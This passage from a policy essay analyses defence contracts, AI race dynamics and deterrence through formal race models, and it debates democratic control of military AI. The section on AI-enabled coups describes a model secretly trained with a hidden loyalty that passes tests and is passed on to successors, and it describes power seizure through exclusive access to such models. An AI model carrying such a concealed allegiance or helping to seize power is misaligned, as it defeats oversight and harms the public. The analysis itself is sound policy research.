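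On this argument, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence threatens every other state, because it could lose control of the system or use it to put its rivals at its mercy. Those rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project, first by secretly disrupting its training runs and, if that fails, by hacking or bombing its data centres. The threat of such attacks should deter any state from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep this deterrence stable, they want states to announce in advance how they would escalate, to build data centres far from cities and to let rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

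Sabotage has a precedent in the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not go ahead, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Chinese case is a problem for MAIM, because a superpower saw a dangerous project coming, had the means to attack it and chose to accept the result. Deciding whether to sabotage an AI project would be even harder, because nobody has defined the point at which a training run becomes a bid for dominance, whereas a bomb test is unmistakable. If rivals wait too long, a copy of the finished model may be running somewhere else.

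Deterrence by sabotage is hard to combine with the plan to win a lead. MAIM depends on every great power remaining able to wreck the others' most ambitious AI projects, whereas Amodei's coalition seeks an advantage that its adversaries cannot overcome, and perhaps a durable one. Hendrycks and colleagues reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China could easily spot it by satellite and would not wait for it to succeed. If the US government secures data centres against hackers, it preserves the American lead but also removes its rivals' mildest way of stopping a project, leaving them with missile strikes.

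The two strategies mostly agree on ordinary military supply. Hendrycks and colleagues call AI-enabled weapons "increasingly essential for military strength" and want states to integrate AI carefully into command systems, but they object to a bid for monopoly. A rival may struggle to tell ordinary supply from such a bid, because a developer could use the same model both to sort intelligence reports and to speed up AI research.

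### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman take the criticism further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They grant two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous, because it could start a war or end in the loss of control over a system stronger than any army. Even a successful project could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect, because the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

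On their account, the United States could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. Its rivals might not grasp what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. It might keep the project secret, but the project's energy use, supply chains and researchers would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety. This last point is a serious problem for the idea that a country could use its lead to slow down and take more care, because a lead wide enough to allow that is also wide enough to provoke an attack.

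Theft creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal American models, it keeps up and the United States has paid for both countries' programmes. If it cannot, China is more tempted to use force. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the losing sides regularly turned to direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence, since players risk nothing by starting a war.

They argue that a decisive advantage would probably require a sudden jump in ability, because rivals could copy or interrupt slow progress. Such a jump would also leave developers the least time to find out whether their methods of control still work. Anyone who expects AI to improve gradually can avoid this conclusion, but then has much less reason to race.

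In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark similarly called the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's security interests.

### What defenders can reply

James Fearon, another contributor to the 2025 collection, disputes the assumption that AGI would give a state a decisive advantage. He argues that it would not let a state destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in one strike, or block every missile sent in return. Such an attack would be enormously complex and impossible to rehearse, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If he is right, a country that falls behind in AI need not fear conquest. That would weaken the case against racing, because the country would have less reason to strike early, and also the case for racing, because democracies that fell behind would be safer.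 Mateusz warns that a race without a decisive winner could still leave both sides in an armed stand-off like the Cold War, with proxy wars that might spread.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner would more likely answer that restraint is impossible. Amodei wrote that authoritarian states would continue even if all companies in democracies stopped, and that he sees no way to enforce an agreement. Aschenbrenner contrasted AI with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. With AI, cheating could bring a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months is enough.

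Katzke and Futerman reply that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is therefore better if *q* is greater than 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

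This low threshold depends on the assumption that winning the race is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would have to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the dispute is about how much winning is worth. Amodei and Aschenbrenner think that a democratic victory could secure freedom for a long time, while Katzke and Futerman think that the winner would probably lose its democracy or control of its AI.

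Trust also depends on inspection. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, with equally bad results, if it holds back. Racing then looks safer, but holding back would look safer if inspections cut the 20 per cent to 5. Katzke and Futerman think such inspections could work because a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the 2025 collection, are more doubtful. They point out that military and civilian AI are often identical in function, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets.

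Aschenbrenner's own estimates support both sides of the debate over whether inspections would work. He expected the largest training clusters to need 100 gigawatts of power, which no country could hide. But he attributed at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, and thought a researcher could pass on the key ideas in an hour's phone call. Inspectors who counted data centres would find a project of that size, but they would miss an algorithmic discovery that made a smaller project sufficient.

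Defenders of today's contracts do not have to win this argument. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can keep a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence. Selling the Pentagon a model that helps find an invasion fleet need not be part of such a race. It is harder to defend a contract on those grounds if it also influences the developer's next, much stronger model, as the July 2025 agreements may.

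## The case that defence ties speed up the race

Critics doubt that anyone can keep ordinary military supply separate from the race to build stronger AI. In their view, defence contracts push rival states and developers to hurry, which then becomes a reason for more contracts. They describe three feedback loops. States react to each other, companies compete for military work, and companies cite a foreign rival to win money and lighter rules from their own government.

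### States reacting to each other

The more Western countries treat AI as a contest with a single winner, the more China feels it must accelerate, and its efforts then seem to justify the West's urgency. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, called this a "dangerous feedback loop". She agrees with supporters of defence work that AI is too powerful to let a rival take the lead. But she points out that Chinese leaders also hear American companies' warnings to Washington. If they come to believe that falling behind means permanent subjection, they have a reason to catch up by any means, including theft, or to disrupt production of the chips American developers need.

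Werner's examples come from trade. The United States restricted exports of chip technology, and China responded by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chip-making. In May 2024, China also announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. These examples show that China reacts to American pressure, but not that it reacts to the Pentagon's purchases of AI.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain how such purchases could add to the pressure. A foreign government may fear that the United States will one day use powerful AI to threaten its survival. It could be somewhat reassured that private companies build the models, but less so if the military can buy them, as the July 2025 agreements allow. Even without contracts, the reassurance may be small. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go,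 Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Accepting military work therefore confirms a rival's suspicion, although refusing it might do little to calm the rival.

Reassurance is hard because a much stronger country could break its promises, and Patell and Guest add that the officials who made them may have left office by then. A government that wanted to be believed would have to sacrifice something to show restraint. American leaders have instead promised victory. Hegseth said that "we will win this race", in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast in August 2026.

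The critics' case is strongest if the race between states has not fully started, because provoking it would then do more harm. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. They contrast this with President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and with a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project. They also see a danger that China might win an all-out race, in addition to the dangers of war and loss of control that Katzke and Futerman described.

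### Companies competing for contracts

Defence contracts also give American developers a reason to outdo each other. Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 requires the Pentagon to choose suppliers partly by how quickly they deliver their newest models, which rewards early release. The Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful use" also favours developers that ask for few limits. Seven companies accepted that condition in the classified-network agreements of 1 May 2026, according to *Pentagon signs deals with seven AI companies for classified military systems*. They had all seen the Pentagon declare Anthropic a supply chain risk two months earlier for refusing it.

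The sums committed so far are too small to give developers much reason to rush. Companies may care more about the contracts that could follow. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, puts the Pentagon's budget for the 2026 fiscal year at $1 trillion, over 13 per cent more than the year before, and even a thousandth of that would be $1 billion. A developer that misses the first contracts may also miss the security clearances and military test data that would help it win later ones.

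Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, predict a "race to the bottom" in how developers and the military judge whether a system is safe enough. They compare AI with nuclear power during the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts should estimate the risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now do both, and use talk of an arms race to justify lower standards. Their comparison also offers some support to defenders of military work, because it suggests that a country can race a rival and keep strict safety limits, provided the racers do not set those limits.

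There is some experimental evidence that competition makes people take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competing against an opponent chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to the opponent's latest move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A developer shut out of military work might react the same way. But the participants had no engineers who might resign and no customers to lose, so the result is better evidence that a company would be tempted to develop unsafely than that it would actually do so.

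### Companies citing a foreign rival

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has done most to describe how companies benefit from talk of a race. Its *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that such talk brings them "patronage" from governments and "insulates them from regulatory friction", because any proposed rule can be presented as helping China. Opponents of a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of competition reforms and a bill on AI accountability all used this argument. More recently, talk of a race has helped to justify subsidies and direct investment. In the institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, Khlaaf said that companies invoke the arms race to "avert safety and security scrutiny" of military uses and to win government favours with unproven technology. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) went further and called the government's support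 for the AI boom "a corporate takeover of state capacity".

AI companies often cite competition with China when they argue against regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), cite OpenAI's claim that limits on training with copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reported that Meta had spent more than $85 million on a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The investor Marc Andreessen said that officials who favour regulation change their minds when he mentions China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often invoked hostility between countries, and that several senators then took up the link between unrestricted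 AI development and American values.

It is harder to show that the argument changes policy, since lawmakers might have rejected the same bills for other reasons. Andreessen has an interest in sounding persuasive, which is a reason to treat his account with caution. The AI Now Institute traces the argument to the mid-2010s, long before the Pentagon signed its agreements with frontier developers, so defence contracts did not create it. But contracts could make it more credible, because a company whose models run on classified networks can say that a rule that slows it down also slows the armed forces.

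Arguments from national security can also hurt the companies that make them. The AI Now Institute notes that export controls have closed large markets to Nvidia and Oracle. Defence suppliers also don't always ask for speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. All four men's companies had signed Pentagon agreements in July 2025. A company gives up little by calling for a general slowdown until the slowdown is binding, but these calls still count against the claim that military suppliers use their position only to demand freedom from restrictions.

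### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used a simple model to show how competition can erode safety. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds. Only the winner's safety level affects this probability, because the other teams never finish their AI.

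Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The laggard can overtake only by setting its safety level more than *d* below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the laggard can therefore win with a safety level just under *s* − *d*, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the laggard values that success at 1 − *e*. Overtaking is better for the laggard if:

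*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

This simplifies to *s* > *d* / *e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses:

*s* = *d* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) derive it as a special case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

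With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. The laggard could overtake with a safety level of almost 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of almost 0.3. It can expect 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from staying behind, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.8, the laggard would expect almost 0.5 from overtaking and only 0.4 from staying behind, so it would overtake. The table shows what happens as the lead and the enmity change.

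| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |

Doubling the enmity halves the leader's safety level, and doubling the lead as well restores it. If defence ties raise both, they lower the risk only if the lead grows proportionally more than enmity. In the last two rows, the lead is 50 per cent larger than in the first row, so the risk rises if enmity grows by 80 per cent and falls if it grows by 20 per cent.

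One exception supports the case for a large lead. Once the lead is as big as the enmity between the teams, the leader can choose complete safety. Enmity cannot exceed 1 in this model, so a lead of 1 makes the race safe at any level of enmity.

However, the lead that matters is the top team's lead over the second, wherever the two are based. If both are American companies, a contract that helps them equally doesn't widen that lead, even if it leaves China further behind. The Pentagon's preference for several suppliers could shrink the lead by helping weaker developers catch up, or increase the number of teams that stay in the race. Having more teams usually increases the danger, because the best two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, every team knows every other team's capability and enmity is 1, the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives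 an average chance of disaster of 70 per cent with two teams and 85 per cent with five.

Defence ties could raise enmity in two ways. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that enmity depends partly on how hostile the rivals already are and partly on how much the loser's security would suffer. They doubt that the United States would have risked as much to build an atomic bomb before Britain as it did to build one before Nazi Germany, or that even bitter enemies would take great risks for a slightly better tank. Military adoption of AI may make a rival seem more hostile. It also makes losing the race more dangerous, because the winner's forces are ready to use what its developers build.

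### Decisive races and knowledge of rivals

In the simplest version of the model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability:

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. If *m* is 0, each state is equally likely to win. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65 per cent of the time if *m* is 6, and over 99 per cent if *m* is 50.

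More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety brings a larger increase in the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race for the atomic bomb followed this pattern. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American project became faster and more secretive. The link between decisiveness and danger is a problem for Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a small lead in AI could grow quickly once AI automates AI research. If he is right, the lead is worth more, but the race for it is also more decisive and so probably more dangerous.

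The danger also depends on what the racers know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that it is lowest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that can fall anywhere between 0 and 2.5, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability, 21 per cent if each knows only its own, and 35 per cent if both are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams may discover that they are almost level and start cutting precautions.

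Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this last comparison depends on how much luck affects who wins. When luck matters more, making the race less decisive, it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. A state that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble, and a state that is level gains less by cutting corners. With an enmity of 0.9, they found that public knowledge becomes more dangerous when decisiveness, *m*, exceeds about 6.

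Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of how knowing more about a rival's progress can either prevent a race or speed one up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built them in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better knowledge might have prevented this race. But when the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed Americans that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, they rushed to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the model, so the examples are not an independent test of it.

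These results are relevant to the risk forecasts and adversary briefings in the contracts that The Intercept obtained. In the model, a state that learns its own capability never makes the race safer and may make it more dangerous. Learning about its rivals can make it safer, unless the race is very decisive. This is a reason to worry about the briefings, but it does little to justify keeping officials ignorant, because they also need the forecasts to prepare for accidents.

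Secrecy between developers is a separate problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can tacitly agree to hold back because each knows that the other will speed up if it cheats. If a company can hide its newest models until release, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so cheating becomes more attractive. Classified versions of models could make this worse. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about internal capabilities, while Armstrong and colleagues found that openness can be dangerous. The findings differ mainly because the teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety levels only once, so they can use information to decide how much to risk but not to check that a rival is keeping to a slower pace.

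### What the models leave out

None of these models can establish that defence ties make the race more dangerous, because they take capability and enmity as given. Establishing it would require knowing how much a contract changes each one, and nobody has measured capability or enmity on the scale the formula uses. The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu also assume teams have fixed resources, so they cannot directly represent a contract that brings in new money.

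Another assumption is that each extra unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. Some safety work does slow developers down, but some makes a model more useful, and a military customer might reject one that behaves unpredictably. If reliability helped to win contracts, competition for them could increase safety. The models also leave out regulators, courts and wars. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team with a large lead has nothing to fear, whereas Katzke and Futerman expect a large lead to invite an attack.

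A large lead can be dangerous even without a war. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied a race that unfolds over time, in which the laggard can use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A desperate laggard may gamble because it has no other way to win. So if military ties raise enmity enough, extending the lead could increase the risk, which the simple formula rules out.

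The simple formula can also understate the risk from losers. Emery-Xu and colleagues considered races in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, as seems likely when several developers are training powerful models. Each competitor then takes less care, because its own precautions protect it less.

It can also be too pessimistic, because it treats a disaster as no worse than a hated rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can regard losing control of superintelligence as worse than a rival's victory, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both do better to pause, even if they care only about themselves. If they think it would be less bad, they race, and they are most tempted to do so when they are almost level. In between, each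 may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader may pause while the laggard races on. So it matters whether defence work makes officials more aware of the danger of losing control or more afraid of losing the race.

Finally, most of these models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, acknowledges that the real race may also involve private companies and smaller states. The US government's enmity towards China may be high while OpenAI's enmity towards Google is low, and a single contract can affect both.

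### Would the race run without defence customers?

Defenders of military work can reply that the race does not depend on it. Developers compete for consumers, office workers, programmers and investors, and the Pentagon's first commitments were small. Some critics of the race make a similar point. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that talk of a contest with China began as a fiction, and that the real race is between companies based mostly in the United States. Responsible Statecraft quotes a scholar who thinks that "commercial and market forces" that states cannot control drive the security dilemma in AI.

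Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this reply, because its two companies have no military customers and care only about profit. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed pace, and once the most advanced AI system gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. Both companies race at full speed if the risk is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

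In the same model, a defence customer could also increase the risk. Suppose that profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both companies race, but by only 5 per cent if both keep to the pace of safety research, which advances half as fast. Racing then gains them 5 percentage points of growth a year, so they are better off holding back only if racing adds a risk of disaster of at least 5 per cent a year. If military demand for the newest AI systems raised growth from racing to 14 per cent, growth at the slower pace would rise to 7 per cent, and so would the threshold. The companies would then accept more danger before slowing down. Today's contracts are probably too small to have that effect, but much larger ones might.

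Others argue that states would race even if their developers refused military work. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Dodge and Hochberg wrote that the United States and China are investing heavily in AI because it can greatly increase a state's power.

The reply is a good argument that ending defence contracts would not end the race, but a weaker argument that the contracts do no harm. Suppose that commercial competition alone produces a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8. The leader's safety level is then 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If military ties raise enmity to 0.9 and leave the lead unchanged, the chance of disaster rises to about 56 per cent, even though the race was already under way without them.

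## The dispute over who should hold power

Models of the AI race treat each state or company as a single player, so they cannot show who inside it would control the AI. Pentagon officials and their supporters fear that unelected companies will decide how a democracy may defend itself. Critics of close defence ties fear that AI will let a few officials or executives act without anyone else's consent.

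### The argument from democratic authority

In February 2026, during the dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, Pentagon CTO Emil Michael told reporters that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write the detailed rules. He said a company that adds its own restrictions is making policy "above and beyond what Congress has passed" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions (Salcedo, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*, 2026).

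The argument for government control is that voters can remove a president who uses force badly but cannot remove the chief executive of an AI company. If that executive's contract forbids a lawful strike, someone voters cannot hold responsible has made a military decision. Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons maker Anduril, said that people who want defence companies to go beyond the law want a "corporatocracy", according to Fortune (2026). He would let the government tell him whom he may sell to. However, Luckey is a defence supplier himself, and a rule against setting conditions would have little effect on a company that does not want to set any.

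The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, supported the Pentagon in court. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) argued that a company cannot market itself as indispensable to the country's future and then decide when the country may use its technology. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, her colleague Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

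Thayer's distinction makes the argument more reasonable but exposes a gap in it. Anthropic's restrictions came from contracts that government officials had signed. Their successors were free to negotiate new terms or buy elsewhere, and did both. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that the Biden officials behind the first Anthropic deals had been "asleep at the wheel". If so, voters have a complaint against those officials, but Anthropic did not take any power from them. Democratic authority gives a government a good reason to reject terms it dislikes, but a much weaker reason to punish a company for proposing them.

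Michael also objected on practical grounds. He had found 25 pages of prohibitions in Anthropic's terms, including a ban on planning missile or bomb strikes, and spent three months putting scenarios to the company. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base while its troops are asleep, and only an AI system can aim a laser at them fast enough. In another, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to respond. By his account, Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions and told him to call whenever he needed another, which he thought unworkable for a department of three million people. Anthropic called this account "patently false". Whoever is right, nobody can write rules in advance for every emergency, and 90 seconds is too little time to phone for an exception. The objection is stronger against a limit on autonomous weapons than against one on mass surveillance, which is rarely so urgent.

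The argument from democratic authority is weakest where elected representatives have not decided anything. Michael said that existing laws on surveillance and regulations on autonomous weapons were enough. Congress passed the surveillance laws, but the Pentagon wrote many of the rules on autonomy and can rewrite them without a vote. Some elected politicians also disagreed with him. The Office of Rep. Whitesides (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that his reported ultimatum to Anthropic risked sidestepping Congress's oversight. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) insisted in another letter that people must make any decision to use deadly force. Neither letter has the force of law, but the defence secretary is only one of the officials who answer to the public.

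80,000 Hours' *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026) rejects the charge that Anthropic's limits were undemocratic. It also rejects the charge that Anthropic was naive to set them because a state will inevitably crush a company that sets conditions on something as powerful as AI. The two charges are hard to reconcile, because a supplier's conditions are not much of a threat to the state's authority if the state is certain to win.

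### A supplier that can change its terms

AFPI and the Pentagon also worry about depending on a company that might change its mind. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic has described the question as routine. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael took it as a warning that the software might stop working or refuse a request during the next raid. AFPI argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter its technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. This argument is sound because a failure during a raid is equally dangerous whatever its cause.

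Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, developed the same concern into a theory. They define "decision sovereignty" as a state's ability to keep control over six parts of any decision that uses AI:

- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model handles each task
- when a model changes
- what it refuses to do
- what the system records
- who gives final approval

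A supplier can weaken this control without giving any orders, by building restrictions into a model, updating it, withdrawing it or keeping its workings hidden. Wei and Shu also describe a slower effect, where officers who use one model for years adapt their expectations to what it will and won't do.

For example, suppose a navy uses a commercial model to search sonar recordings for submarines. The supplier releases an update that makes the model more cautious, so it marks more recordings as "uncertain" and the navy sends out fewer patrols. The company has changed naval operations without meaning to. Under Wei and Shu's design, the navy would keep the old version until it had tested the new one. State-owned software would sit between the models and their users, choose a model for each task, keep records and require a person's approval for any action with serious consequences. Before buying,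 the navy would check that its mission could continue if one supplier withdrew or changed its policy.

Wei and Shu did not test the design, and they keep its internal methods secret. Even so, most of their advice would be useful to any military, including one happy with its supplier's usage policy. However, they treat the state as a single decision-maker. Their design would give the state control over what a model refuses, but a state includes generals, judges, inspectors and a president, who may want different things. If a general's own staff can switch off a model's refusals, the model is no obstacle when he orders surveillance of an opposition party.

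### From AI to a seizure of power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. They start by observing that coups have always needed many people's help. Soldiers have to occupy the television station, and officials have to carry out the new government's orders. Plotters know that any of these people might refuse.

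A loyal AI workforce could let a leader seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. The government might first replace these people with AI for ordinary reasons, such as cost and speed, and build the systems to obey whoever leads the government. If the leader later ordered the systems to arrest the opposition, few people would be left who could refuse to help.

An example with invented numbers shows how much replacing people with AI could matter. Suppose an illegal order needs 100 people, any of whom could stop it by refusing, and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If AI reduces the number of people needed to five, the chance rises to 0.97⁵, or about 86 per cent.

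Soldiers watch what others do, so they do not decide independently whether to obey an order. Copies of an AI model are even less independent. Ten thousand copies that receive the same order will probably respond in much the same way, so they provide closer to one chance of refusal than ten thousand. How developers train the model therefore matters a great deal.

People who build the technology can refuse too. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over the issues that Anthropic had raised. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" deserved more deliberation. Her resignation showed the public that someone inside the company objected, though it did not end OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. If AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will be able to protest this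 way.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel predicts that within 20 years AI will make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the armed forces, government and private companies. He also says that language models probably do not do critical work yet. The 99 per cent figure is a guess, and a coup could succeed with a smaller share if the plotters had enough loyal machines to overcome the people who could still resist. Still, the paperwork for which the Pentagon plans to use ChatGPT is very different from helping to overcome resistance to a coup.

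An executive at an AI company could give a model a hidden loyalty by secretly training it to serve him while behaving normally in every test. If the company also used the model to develop its successors, the model could pass the loyalty on to them. If the military bought the model and installed it in autonomous weapons, the weapons would act for the executive when he gave a signal. He would not need to control the entire army, since Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to a military system, but that is only mildly reassuring because a loyalty designed to pass tests would be hard to find.

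The last danger is exclusive access. Developers often have better models than those they sell. If only a few executives or officials could use a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, they could use it to gain power in stages. They might break into their opponents' email, use what they found to help win an election, and then weaken the courts. This would not require the army to use AI. *AGI and World Government*, by the research organisation Forethought, considers an extreme case in which AI improves so quickly that whoever builds AGI first can decide everyone else's future. That developer could hand power back to others, but only if it chose to. Forethought acknowledges that some of this is speculative.

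Defence ties could contribute to all of these dangers. Military purchases would provide the machines that a loyal workforce or a hidden loyalty depends on, and briefings on future models could give officials exclusive knowledge. However, ties can also reduce the danger from executives, because a company that has to brief the government finds it harder to keep a powerful model to itself. The effect of the briefings depends largely on who receives them. If only the defence secretary's staff hear about a new capability, they gain an advantage over everyone else in government. Congressional committees are better able to check how the secretary uses the capability if they are briefed too.

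A government can also gain too much power without a coup. In a brief to the appeals court, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and warned of the dangers of applying AI to it. Michael told Pirate Wires that mass surveillance was not his department's business because "we're not the FBI". That does not rule out mass surveillance by the FBI, which can also buy AI.

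### Suppliers with power over the state

Some critics worry more about ordinary corporate influence than about coups. Chen, Park and Pasternack (2025), in *Booming Military Spending on AI is a Windfall for Tech*, argue that AI companies that make themselves essential to national defence will be able to use public power for private profit. The Pentagon committed $415 billion to contracts in the 2022 fiscal year, about half of its budget authority. Chen and colleagues expect technology companies to find it easier to avoid oversight as they become more involved in national security. They also describe how military tools come into domestic use, with a company training image recognition on civilian data, adapting it for military surveillance and then selling the proven product to the police.

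This complaint is close to AFPI's, because both object to private companies having leverage over a government. AFPI fears that a supplier will refuse a government's requests, whereas Chen and colleagues fear that one eager to help will receive favours in return, such as weaker privacy rules. Such favours may be harder to notice than a refusal, because neither side has a reason to publicise them. However, Chen and colleagues do not identify a rule that an AI company escaped because of a defence contract, so their argument is better read as a warning than as a finding.

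The dispute with Anthropic offers some evidence against both fears. Anthropic's important military work did not protect it from the government, and its objections did not stop the military from using Claude. Abiri (2026) recounts in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that Claude was so deeply integrated into classified systems that it continued to process targets in Iran after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it.

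### Proposals to merge the leading projects

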